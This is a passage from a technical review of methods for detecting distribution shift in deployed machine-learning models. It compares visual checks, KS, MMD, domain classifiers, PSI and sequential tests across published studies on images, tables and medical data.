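In the four-cell example, whether a PCA plot shows the change depends on the other columns. With only two features, the plot is a rotated scatter plot, and the change is obvious because the points at 00 and 11 are 90% reference and those at 01 and 10 are 90% current. If we add fifty coin-flip columns and fit PCA to both samples together, all 52 columns look like independent coin flips, so PCA is no more likely to pick out the two that reveal the change than any other pair.

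As we saw earlier, PCA fitted only to the reference data would still pick out the pair, given enough rows. Along the first axis of that plot, 90% of reference points would fall in two outer bands, and 90% of current points would fall in a band between them.

### Evidence on false gaps and false mixing

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, tested something very close to the visual check for drift. They used gene measurements from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus to see how well cells from the two groups mixed. For each cell, they calculated the fraction of its nearest neighbours from its own group, first in the full data and then on a UMAP plot.

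The plot could give the opposite answer to the full data. With one way of scaling the data, the groups were well mixed in the full data but looked more separate on the plot. With another, the full data contained cells whose neighbours all came from their own group, but the plot looked well mixed. Populations that seemed to exist in only one group also appeared or disappeared when the number of neighbours was changed from 5 to 50. An analyst looking for regions of one colour could therefore have concluded from the same data either that the groups differed or that they did not.

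Across several datasets, Chari and Pachter found that, on average, fewer than 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP plot were among its true 30. They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE or UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected to the measures, because t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve distances. They instead looked at each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the plot. On t-SNE and UMAP plots, these neighbours indicated the correct cell type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. Between 15% and 40% of them were also among the cell's true ten nearest neighbours, compared with less than 5% for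 the other two. The cell types came from clustering, which could have biased the comparison, but simulated data with known types gave the same ranking.

This is good evidence that a cluster on a t-SNE or UMAP plot often corresponds to a real group. However, a drift check also depends on how the two samples mix within each group, and Lause and colleagues replied only to the elephant argument, not to the findings about mixing.

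A shifted input can also end up inside a familiar cluster. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, used t-SNE to plot a trained network's features for a mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of textures such as fabric. Some of the textures landed in compact clusters of deer, trucks or cars. On a plot coloured by sample, these textures would look like ordinary photographs from the current sample.

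To explain this, they held a t-SNE plot of two overlapping clusters fixed and added one point, which they moved gradually in the original space from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other. Near the halfway point, a slight move in the original space made the point's best position on the plot jump from one cluster to the other. An input that resembles both groups therefore appears to belong firmly to one.

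### Sensitivity to a few inputs

A few unusual inputs can rearrange a whole plot. Bergam and colleagues plotted 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, then added one point at the average of all the data. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, because in so many dimensions most points are closer to the average than to any other point. A data pipeline that fills missing values with column averages would put an entirely empty row in about the same position. A single such point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shape of its clusters.

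PCA has a different weakness in that extreme values can rotate its axes. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) plotted 6,188 cells from a worm, then added copies of outlying cells. Adding 1% more cells this way left only one of several developmental paths clear on the PCA plot. In a separate test on points from a rolled-up sheet, slight noise broke connections on the UMAP plot, and the breaks differed from run to run.

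Several tools score how far to trust each point on a plot. Liu, Ma and Zhong measure how far a point moves when its input changes moderately. This score ranked one of the misplaced textures above a genuine member of the cluster 75% of the time. *MEDAL* (2026) uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software that looks for neighbourhoods the plot has broken up. The software flagged 425 of the 10,000 points in a UMAP plot of a scanned mammoth skeleton.

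The scores can give different results. When t-SNE split a rolled-up sheet in two, the score from Liu, Ma and Zhong marked the points along the split, while two older methods marked most of the plot as unreliable. None of these scores tests whether two samples differ, so a plot can score well and still fail to show a shift.

### A more careful check

Most of these problems are easy to reduce, though not to eliminate:

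1. Plot equal numbers of reference and current inputs, so that the larger sample doesn't dominate.
2. Fit t-SNE or UMAP to both samples together. When Chari and Pachter placed evenly scattered random points on an existing UMAP plot of cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells. For PCA, make a second plot with axes fitted to the reference data alone, since pooling can cancel a change in correlation.
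3. Draw the points in random order. If the software draws all the current points last, they will cover the reference points and make a mixed region look new.
4. Repeat the plot with several random seeds and several perplexities or neighbour counts, and ignore regions that come and go.
5. Make a control plot of two random halves of the reference data, with the same settings and as many points of each colour as the main plot.
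6. Run a two-sample test on the full embeddings, such as MMD or a domain classifier.

The control plot shows what the method does when nothing has changed. Wattenberg and colleagues found that t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 produced striking clumps from 500 random points that had no clusters. If regions of one colour are as large in the control plot as in the main plot, they are not evidence of a shift.

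Random halves of the reference data can understate ordinary variation when the data were collected over time. Consecutive video frames, for example, will fall into both halves, so the colours will mix well even though two ordinary days of video might form separate clusters. Comparing two periods from the reference data gives a more realistic control.

An analyst can also turn the visual check into a permutation test by shuffling the colours in the main plot, without moving the points, to make 19 more versions, and asking a colleague who hasn't seen the original to pick the odd one out. If there is no shift and the inputs are exchangeable, the colleague has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice gives a p-value of 0.05. The test accounts for the human tendency to see patterns in noise, but it can't recover a difference that the dimensionality reduction has removed.

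An analyst who picks the most one-sided region on a plot and then tests the same points in step 6 will get too many false alarms. It is better to define the region in the full embedding space and count how often fresh inputs from each sample fall in it.

If the test detects a shift but the plot looks unchanged, the test is more reliable, as the example with 200 features shows. A small cluster of current points in the plot is still worth inspecting even if the test detects no shift. Five corrupted images among a thousand may hardly affect the test result, but someone who opens them will recognise the fault immediately.

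Colouring the points by camera, collection date or software version can suggest a cause of the shift. De Bodt and colleagues cite cases in which such plots exposed duplicated samples and incorrect labels. They recommend using plots to form such hypotheses and checking each one by other means.

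## Which methods detected shift best when tested side by side?

No method performed best in every comparison. KS tests did well when a shift changed many features separately, while kernel and divergence methods did better when it changed the correlations between features. Domain classifiers were best at detecting a changed mix of patients, provided they had enough images to train on. Some of the differences arose because the studies often used different thresholds or amounts of data for different methods.

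### Failing Loudly

Rabanser and colleagues ran a comparison that several later ones build on. They used photographs from CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits from MNIST, which have 784 pixels each. From each dataset they took between 10 and 10,000 test images, altered them, and tested whether they matched a set of unaltered images.

They tried ten kinds of alteration. Three added noise of increasing strength, and three rotated, moved and zoomed the images by increasing amounts. One made small adversarial changes computed to fool the classifier, and one removed images of a single class. The other two combined image changes with a change in the mix of classes. They applied each alteration to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images and repeated every setting with five random splits. The percentages below are shares of 300 comparisons, all tested at the 5% significance level.

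| Input to the test | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier's probabilities | KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% | – |
| Classifier's predicted class | Chi-square | 22% | 46% | 57% |
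| Domain classifier | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The kernel tests use at most 1,000 images because they take too long on larger samples. An untrained autoencoder has random weights, so it works like a random projection, in this case to 32 values.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test on the classifier's probabilities, a form of black box shift detection, had the highest detection rate at every sample size from 20 images up. The domain classifier did badly with few images, but with 1,000 it detected shift almost as often as KS on raw pixels.

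Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing one variable at a time did about as well as MMD, despite the Bonferroni correction. The successful KS tests used ten class probabilities, each of which combines many pixels. On raw pixels, KS detected 54% of shifts, about the same as MMD and 16 percentage points less than KS on the probabilities, so the result is not good evidence for running KS on raw features.

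The choice of shifts also helped KS. Noise, rotation, zoom and the removal of a class all change the brightness distribution of individual pixels. None of the ten shifts changed only how pixels depend on one another, so the experiment could not reveal the main weakness of single-feature tests, which is that they miss such changes.

Detection rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the shift. With 1,000 images, the KS test on the probabilities detected the strongest noise 87% of the time and the weakest only 10%. It detected the removal of images from one class 40% of the time, but when only one class remained, 20 images were enough to detect the shift every time. The detection rate fell from 84% to 54% when an alteration affected 10% of the images instead of all of them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might suit such cases better.

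The tests also detected a shift that nobody had simulated, between the official training and test sets of MNIST. The domain classifier's most confident predictions included many sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. A KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference had little effect on the digit classifier.

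### The Trendyol study: images and artificial streams

In October 2026, Pullu and colleagues, most of them at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, compared five tests in three settings. The tests were KS on each feature, KS on random projections, exact MMD, MMD with random Fourier features (the faster approximation), and sliced Wasserstein distance.

A later study began by repeating part of Failing Loudly to check its software. Its detection rates for the two KS tests and exact MMD differed from the original ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. The two largest gaps, both 14 points, were for KS on random projections, and the researchers could not fully explain one of them.

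The repeat also shows that the best test depended on the shift. KS on pixels needed far fewer images than MMD to detect noise in every image. When a whole class was missing, MMD typically detected the change with 500 images, while KS on pixels needed 10,000. When only 10% of images were noisy, KS again needed 10,000 images, and MMD typically failed to detect the shift with 1,000, the largest sample it was tested on (median p-value near 0.4).

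Adversarial changes were harder still. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, MMD detected them in one of 15 comparisons and the KS tests in none.

In the second setting, the 20 artificial streams described at the start, kernel and projection tests detected the change in all five families, while chi-square tests and divergences on single features detected it in only one. KS tests on each column, including the class column, detected it in three families and missed it completely in the other two, SINE and MIXED.

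Pullu and colleagues caution that the kernel tests may have responded to a change in how common each class was. This seems unlikely for the MIXED streams. With windows of 5,000 rows, MMD detected every change in those streams and KS detected none, although a KS test on the class column should detect a change of three or four percentage points with windows that large. MMD had probably detected a change in how class and features were related.

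### The Trendyol study: 137.5 million rows

The third setting was a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system. Of its 158 scalar columns, 148 contained only zeros, so the tests used the other ten and a label.

The table had no real outcome to use as a label, so the team created one. At first, a row's label was "yes" if a product collection looked at all similar to the item it was based on, which was true of 22% of rows. From a point 60% of the way through the data, some rows switched to a rule based on similar text, which would give "yes" for 45% of rows. The switch was sudden, gradual, steady or recurring, and each pattern had a strong and a weak version. At their peaks, the strong versions changed about 26% of labels and the weak versions about 1.4%.

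The team then divided the rows into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million each and compared every bucket with a fixed reference sample. The table gives the correlation between each test's statistic and the expected share of changed labels, and how often the test flagged drifted and unchanged buckets. The table's first two rows cover only strong drift, and the others average the results for strong and weak drift.

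| Test | Correlation with drift | Drifted buckets flagged | Unchanged buckets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, random Fourier features | 0.940 | 80.4% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.819 | 82.7% | About 10% |
| KS on each feature | −0.085 | 100% | 100% |
| KS on random projections | 0.109 | 100% | 100% |
| Exact MMD | −0.022 | 100% | 98.4% |

KS on each feature failed because of two columns of identification numbers, one with 5.9 million distinct values. The test compared the first 10,000 reference rows with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, and the identification numbers differed systematically between these two samples. The KS distance for those columns was about 0.20 with or without drift, but only about 0.06 for the label that had really changed. The method reports the largest distance, so the label had no influence on the result. Pullu and colleagues deliberately kept the identifiers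 because real tables often contain them. They suggest removing such columns or matching how the two samples are drawn, but tested neither.

Exact MMD may have failed because the reference rows differed from every bucket, as the identifiers suggest. If they did, a permutation test should raise an alarm every time. This is a simpler explanation than the one suspected in the paper, that the bandwidth varied slightly between buckets. The Fourier version avoided the problem because its threshold was set using the buckets before the drift, which already included any constant difference. It also used all the rows in each bucket, while exact MMD used only 3,000. The results therefore don't show that the Fourier approximation is better than the exact statistic, but they do show that it is practical. It took 2.7 seconds per bucket, compared with 36 seconds for exact MMD on its much smaller sample.

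The false alarm rate of 3.2% comes from a single unusual bucket, whose collections were 19% larger than those in the reference data and whose similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower. This bucket also largely determined the threshold of 0.003. The averages in the paper imply that the other 28 buckets before the drift had a mean of roughly 0.00006, so a threshold set without the unusual bucket would probably have been much lower and might have detected more of the gradual drift.

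When the drift was weak, the Fourier version flagged no drifted buckets. Sliced Wasserstein flagged 10% to 17% of them, but it also flagged 8% to 10% of unchanged buckets. A lower threshold might not have helped the Fourier version. Its statistic is a squared distance, so changing 18 times fewer labels makes the signal about 300 times smaller.

The experiment is also a poor test of whether these methods can detect interactions, because the tests used the label as well as the inputs, and the label's distribution changed. By the study's parameters, the share of "yes" labels should have risen from 22% to about 32% under strong drift, a change that is obvious from the label counts alone. Even weak drift should have raised the share by about 0.6 percentage points. With 100,000 reference rows and 2.75 million current ones, that would give a χ² of about 18 on the label column alone, well above the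 5% threshold of 3.84, as long as nothing else was changing the share.

Sliced Wasserstein had a slightly higher detection rate than the Fourier version, but it used an uncalibrated fixed threshold of 0.05. On unshifted images, the same threshold gave false alarms 50% to 100% of the time. The study ran each scenario only once, with at most 21 drifted buckets, so a detection rate of 95% means 20 out of 21, with an uncertainty interval of 77% to 99%.

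### Equal samples in simulated data

Simulations that give every method the same data avoid some of these problems. In the earlier results, Tan and colleagues limited each method's computing time, so KS could use far more rows than the others. In a second experiment, they gave every method 5,000 current rows and two reference samples of the same size, with 100 normally distributed features.

The KS tests used a Bonferroni correction. The other methods used the batched t-test described earlier, with 50 batches of 100 rows. The KL estimates used nearest neighbours. The table shows each method's detection rate for three of the changes.

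| Change in all 100 features | KS | MMD | Wasserstein | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means rise by 0.03 standard deviations | 87% | 48% | 7% | 3% |
| Variances rise by 5% | 12% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Correlations rise from 0 to 0.06 | 5% | 45% | 6% | 94% |

Each method has a different weakness. KS was best at detecting changes in the means, but it detected changes in the correlations only as often as its intended false alarm rate. Wasserstein distance detected the higher variances every time, probably because they push all the rows further apart, while changes in the correlations leave the total variance unchanged.

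KL did well even though nearest-neighbour estimates are badly biased with this many features. The t-test compares estimates between the training and reference data with estimates between the training and current data. Both sets have much the same bias, so it largely cancels out.

(The paper's formula gives the samples with changed variances or correlations a mean of 1. KS would then have detected every one of them, so this is presumably a misprint.)

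These were broad, regular shifts, and the ranking might be different for a table where only two columns have changed.

Tan and colleagues also trained a small neural network on simulated examples of past drift to combine the p-values from all four methods. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 58% for KL alone, but it raised false alarms in 9% of unshifted samples, compared with 4% for KL. Its training examples also contained the same kinds of drift as the test.

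### Monitoring libraries on aerial photographs

Two programs can give different results for a test with the same name. In November 2026, Almansour and Tonguz compared three open-source libraries on the aerial photographs described at the start, using three networks and two shifted collections.

Two of the libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, test whole windows of images, in this case 16, 32 or 64 at a time. Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test needed fewer images than NannyML's Hellinger detector. Results for the same method also varied between networks and between collections.

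KS was the only method run in both libraries, and Alibi-Detect's version was faster. Alibi-Detect's MMD test needs more computation than its KS test but was faster because it ran on a graphics processor. These times leave out the wait for enough images to fill a window, which could matter more on a drone.

The third library, PyTorch-OOD, scores images one at a time. Most of its methods took less than a millisecond per image, but when set to catch 95% of one group, they wrongly included 83% to 88% of the other.

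Almansour and Tonguz measured how often each window method flagged shifted windows, but not how often it flagged unshifted ones, so a method that flagged every window would have scored 100%. The difference between the scores for Cramér-von Mises and Hellinger could therefore reflect their alarm settings as much as their ability to detect shift. Moving to a different image collection also changes locations, cameras and image processing together, so we can't tell from the results which kind of change each method detects best.

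### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

Hospital data provide naturally occurring shifts. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. They applied MMD to 512 values from an autoencoder, to a diagnostic model's 14 outputs, and to both together.

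The combined version detected one shift during the first wave of COVID-19 and another as that wave ended, both with a delay. The model's average accuracy at ranking sick patients above healthy ones barely changed. Patients were arriving with a new disease while fewer people were coming to hospital with other illnesses, and either change could have triggered the alarm.

Kore and colleagues then created smaller shifts by adding patients from one group to samples of 4,000 images. The combined test detected the shift with an extra 5% of patients aged 18–35, but needed an extra 30% of patients aged 65 or over. They could not explain the difference and worry that such monitoring could protect some groups better than others.

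Group size is part of the explanation. Young adults made up only 6% of patients, so an extra 5% raised their share to almost 11%. Older patients already made up 62%, so an extra 5% raised their share only to 64%. Even a chi-square test on the recorded ages would easily detect the first change (χ² = 58) and probably miss the second (χ² = 3.1). But group size doesn't explain everything, because the tests detected extra inpatients, who were 57% of patients, more easily than extra outpatients, who were 19%.

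With 4,000 images, the combined test detected a 40% addition of male patients, but with 500 the p-value never fell below 0.1. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The study did not include KS tests or PCA, so its results don't establish whether MMD was the best choice.

### Patient subgroups in eye scans

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, more directly compared a domain classifier, MMD with a deep kernel, and KS tests on the outputs of a model that grades diabetic eye disease, using 130,486 retinal images. The shifts they tested concentrated the current sample on one subgroup, so no single image was unusual. Such a shift can matter because the model caught 50% of serious cases in one ethnic group and 79% in another.

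The table shows how often the two trained methods detected these shifts with 1,000 images for training and 100 for testing.

| Subgroup shift | Domain classifier | Deep-kernel MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions | 100% | 40% |
| Ethnicity | 84% | 35% |
| Lower image quality | 81% | 15% |
| Sex | 8% | 12% |

KS on the model's outputs also detected the shift towards patients with other conditions every time with 100 images, and it needed no extra training. It did not detect the shift in sex. Only the domain classifier did, and it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79% with 500 test images. Doctors can't tell a patient's sex from a retina, so the difference must be subtle.

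The domain classifier did better in Koch and colleagues' tests than in Failing Loudly, where it was among the weakest methods on small samples. Koch and colleagues had far more training data and gave their classifier a large network. When they used a small network like the one in their MMD test, the classifier's detection rate for lower image quality fell from 100% to 18% with 500 test images, below the 42% for MMD. The network therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice between a classifier and a kernel.

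All three methods easily detected images whose quality was worse than anything in the reference data. The two trained methods needed only 100 training images for this. The domain classifier and KS then needed about 50 test images, and MMD about 200.

### Detection without harm

More sensitive methods also detect changes that don't affect the model. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and lower contrast. With 200 images per sample, MMD raised an alarm in 97% of cases when applied to two classifiers' internal features and in 52% when applied to five of the outputs. Both had false alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unaltered images, so the difference did not come from a looser threshold.

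The team then changed the internal features in directions that the final layer ignores, which left every output the same. The test on internal features detected all six of these changes, and the test on outputs detected none. For the altered X-rays, the average change in the predicted probabilities was a better guide than the tests on internal features to how much quality those probabilities had lost. The tests on internal features were no better a guide than assuming the average loss every time.

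Results on tabular health records are similar. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) compared several tests and representations on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, after adding noise or swapping features. They chose MMD on the outputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital. In *Failing Loudly*, KS worked much better than MMD on a model's outputs, so the best test for the same kind of input can vary with the data.

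The chosen method detected changes in age group and in admissions from nursing homes, but not a change in the mix of men and women. The model performed about equally well for both sexes, so missing this shift may not have mattered much. Long windows can hide short disruptions. The method found no shift between the whole COVID-19 period and earlier years, but it found one in April 2020 when it used 14-day windows.

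### Results by type of shift

The table below gives the most relevant result for each method and type of shift. Percentages are the share of shifts detected, and they are not directly comparable across studies because the sizes of the shifts and samples differ. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies measured separately. The two results from Liu, Xu and colleagues come from their deep-kernel experiments, described earlier.

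| Method | Single features | Interaction | New or missing cluster | Rare subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each raw feature | Tan and colleagues: 87% for slightly higher means | Tan and colleagues: 5% for correlations of 0.06 | Pullu and colleagues: at most 27% for a missing class | Pullu and colleagues: needed 10,000 images when 10% were noisy |
| MMD on raw features | Tan and colleagues: 48% for the same means | Tan and colleagues: 45% for the same correlations | Pullu and colleagues: 60% on digits, 27% on photographs | Pullu and colleagues: usually missed 10% noisy images in 1,000 |
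| Wasserstein distance | Tan and colleagues: 7% for means, 100% for variances | Tan and colleagues: 6% | – | – |
| KL from nearest neighbours | Tan and colleagues: 3% for means, 100% for variances | Tan and colleagues: 94% | – | – |
| KS on a classifier's outputs | Rabanser and colleagues: 87% for strong noise | – | Koch and colleagues: 100% for very poor images, with about 50 | Koch and colleagues: 100% for patients with other conditions |
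| MMD on a learned or random representation | Rabanser and colleagues: 100% for strong noise | Liu, Xu and colleagues: 66% for one changed pair in ten features | Kore and colleagues: detected the first COVID-19 wave, with a delay | Kore and colleagues: detected 5% extra young adults in 4,000 images |
| Domain classifier | – | Liu, Xu and colleagues: 47% for the same pair | Koch and colleagues: 100% for very poor images, with about 50 | Koch and colleagues: 100% for patients with other conditions |

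## When should a difference raise an alarm?

A detected shift may not require action. In a large sample, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and many real shifts leave a model's accuracy unchanged. A test that runs every day will also eventually raise a false alarm. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how large a difference matters and how many false alarms the team can tolerate.

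### Large samples make tiny differences significant

With a million rows in each sample, the KS test at the 5% level reports a shift when the two cumulative curves are only 0.0019 apart. The mean of a normally distributed feature has to move by 0.005 standard deviations to produce that gap, which is about a third of a millimetre for adult heights.

Evidently AI ran an experiment on three real features, raising every value by 0.5% of the feature's mean. The KS test detected this once the samples had more than about 100,000 rows. PSI didn't detect it at any sample size. With 100,000 rows, PSI crossed the 0.1 threshold only when the values rose by more than 10%.

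The company suggests running the KS test on a smaller sample of a large dataset. With 1,000 rows in each sample, the test doesn't flag gaps below about 0.06, but the result depends partly on which rows the analyst draws. It is simpler to keep all the data and compare the distance itself with a tolerance. With a million rows in each sample, the measured KS distance is within 0.003 of the true one at least 95% of the time, so a team that only cares about gaps above 0.05 can check whether the measured distance exceeds 0.05.

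The default limits described earlier, 0.1 for Evidently's scaled Wasserstein distance and 1.4 for DataEval's ratio, are tolerances of this kind. If a normal feature's mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations, the KS distance is about 0.04, roughly twenty times the smallest gap a KS test can detect with a million rows.

A tolerance on the whole sample can miss a large change in a small group, so important groups need their own comparisons. If 2% of customers move by four standard deviations, the scaled Wasserstein distance is only 0.08. When Evidently AI shifted 20% of the rows, PSI detected only very large changes, such as a shift equal to the feature's mean.

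### Daily tests and false alarms

A daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰), if the days are independent. A Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% by 30, but a deployed model has no fixed end date, so the number of tests isn't known in advance. It is more practical to choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 0.1% per day, which gives one false alarm about every 1,000 days. A permutation test needs at least 999 shuffles to produce a p-value that low.

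In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on Adult Income, a census dataset with 14 features. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference sample, so every alarm was false. The table shows the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five runs. LSDD, or least-squares density difference, is a kernel method that directly estimates the difference between two densities.

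| Batch size | PSI | Domain classifier | KS | LSDD | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

PSI used ten bins and a fixed threshold of 0.2. By the chi-square calibration described earlier, the PSI between a batch of 50 and a very large reference sample exceeds 0.2 by chance 35% of the time. If any of 14 independent features can raise the alarm, a false alarm will occur nearly every day. But by the same calculation, batches of 100 would produce only about 7 alarm days, far fewer than the 29 Singh observed.

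The results fit much better if PSI compared each batch with a reference sample of the same size, and if about five features behaved like independent ten-bin features.

| Batch size | Observed alarm days | Very large reference, 14 features | Equal-sized reference, 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 6.7 | 26.5 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 11.4 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
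| 250 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

This is a guess, since Singh says only that the reference was fixed, and we chose the number five to fit the results. Rare values that left some bins empty could also have raised PSI. Either way, the alarms came from using the same threshold for every batch size. Evidently AI says PSI gives the same result regardless of sample size, but its experiment used samples of at least 1,000 rows, where chance adds only about 0.02 to a ten-bin PSI.

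The other methods raised fewer alarms than they should have. A 5% test should raise a false alarm on about 5% of days, or 1.5 days in 30, but across all batch sizes MMD raised alarms on only 0.6% of days and KS on 0.7%. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the counts in the tables are identical with and without it. The corrected threshold was about 0.7%, close to the observed alarm rates, so the uncorrected runs may have used it too.

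Singh also simulated a real shift in which only age changed, rising gradually over ten days, with batches of 200. When ages rose by up to 20 years, KS raised an alarm on 90% of the drifted days, PSI on 84%, LSDD on 74% and the domain classifier on 46%. MMD never detected the change. When ages rose by up to 5 years, PSI raised an alarm on 40% of days and KS on 30%, but PSI gave eight times as many false alarms as KS.

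KS is well suited to detecting a change in one column, and the experiment included no changes in how columns interact. MMD may also have failed partly because the columns had different scales. Adult Income has a column of survey weights that average about 190,000, and Singh's list of preprocessing steps doesn't include rescaling. If the columns weren't rescaled, a 20-year difference in age would hardly affect the distance between two rows.

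### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A sequential test lets a team check the result after every new row without raising the false alarm rate. One kind works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Pair the next current row with a reference row that the test has not used before, and put the two in random order.
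3. Have a domain classifier guess which row is current.
4. Multiply the stake by 1.5 if the guess is right and by 0.5 if it is wrong.
5. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If there is no shift and the rows are independent, no classifier can guess right more than half the time. The average multiplier is then ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so the bets are fair and the stake is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. The team can retrain the classifier at any time, as long as the classifier makes each guess before it receives the answer.

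In the four-cell example, the best classifier is right 90% of the time, and betting half the stake on each pair raises it to 20 after about ten pairs. If the classifier were right only 55% of the time, the same bets would usually lose money, but betting a tenth of the stake would raise it to 20 after about 600 pairs.

A long period without change makes a later change slower to detect. When nothing has changed, the stake typically shrinks by about 13% per pair, because a win followed by a loss leaves 0.75 of it. After 1,000 such pairs, the stake would take nearly 500 more to return to 1, even under the four-cell change. One solution is to reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, but with a threshold of 10,000 the average wait for a false alarm is still at least 10,000 pairs. Under the four-cell change, the stake would reach that threshold after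 about 31 pairs.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies sequential testing to a model's errors instead of its inputs. Its null hypothesis is that the error has not risen too far above its pre-deployment level, so a harmless shift should not trigger an alarm. Tests of this kind usually need some labels. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) note that an earlier sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas requires the true labels, immediately or after a delay.

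### Rows that depend on one another

A permutation test assumes that the rows are exchangeable, but consecutive measurements often resemble each other. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every minute, and the correlation between readings is 0.9 for neighbours and falls geometrically as the gap between them grows. A thousand readings then give about as much information about the mean as 53 independent ones. A test at the 5% level that treats them as independent will raise a false alarm about 65% of the time.

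Cai, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Distributional change point analysis*, tested this with methods that search a time series for points where its distribution changes. They simulated normal data with 80 to 400 features and 400 to 2,000 time points, with no change in distribution. In some series, the observations were independent over time. In others, the correlation between consecutive observations either varied smoothly between 0.2 and 0.8 or alternated between 0.3 and 0.7.

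The paper compares its own method with three others, based on nearest-neighbour graphs, kernels and pairwise distances. With independent rows, the three reported a change in 2% to 8.5% of the series. With dependent rows, all three reported a change in every series, whatever its length. The paper's method reported a change in 4% to 6.5% of the series throughout. The experiment didn't include a constant correlation, but the sensor example suggests that one would also have caused many false alarms.

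The new method compares neighbouring time windows using waves like those that make up the Gaussian kernel, but each wave uses only two randomly chosen features. To set the threshold, the method computes many differences between short neighbouring stretches of the series and multiplies them by random numbers. The rows within each stretch stay in order, so the threshold reflects how they depend on one another.

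Cai and colleagues also analysed recordings of 265 units in a mouse's brain, lasting about 21 minutes. Their method found 50 changes, while the other methods found 890 to 1,590. Nobody knows the true number, and even the shorter list is uncertain because only 22 of the 50 appeared under all nine combinations of settings they tried.

A simpler remedy is to shuffle whole blocks, such as days, patients or machines, instead of single rows. Another is to calibrate the threshold on past time windows, which already contain the usual dependence. The Trendyol team set the threshold this way for its Fourier version of MMD.

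### Harmful and harmless shifts

Ginsberg gives an example of a harmless shift and a harmful one. Blacking out the corners of images of handwritten digits left a classifier's accuracy near 100%, because the digits are in the middle. The harmful shift affected a heart disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and then used on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The distributions of its nine features looked similar in the two groups, but the model ranked a patient with the disease above one without it 85% of the time on familiar data and only 42% of the time on the new patients, which is worse than guessing.

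If p(y|x) is unchanged, a shift can't raise the error rate by more than the total variation distance (TV) between the old and new input distributions, because the set of inputs that the model gets wrong can't gain more probability than that. For example, a shift with a TV of 0.02 can lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. But a domain classifier gives only a lower bound on TV, so failing to find a shift doesn't establish that the true TV is small. If p(y|x) has changed, this limit doesn't apply. p(y|x) may have changed in the heart disease data, since such a change is one way a model could end up worse than guessing.

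One way to focus on harm is to weight each feature by its importance to the model. Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, did this for a classifier of internet traffic. They measured the drift sᵢ of each feature with a KS test or scaled Wasserstein distance and computed

S = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

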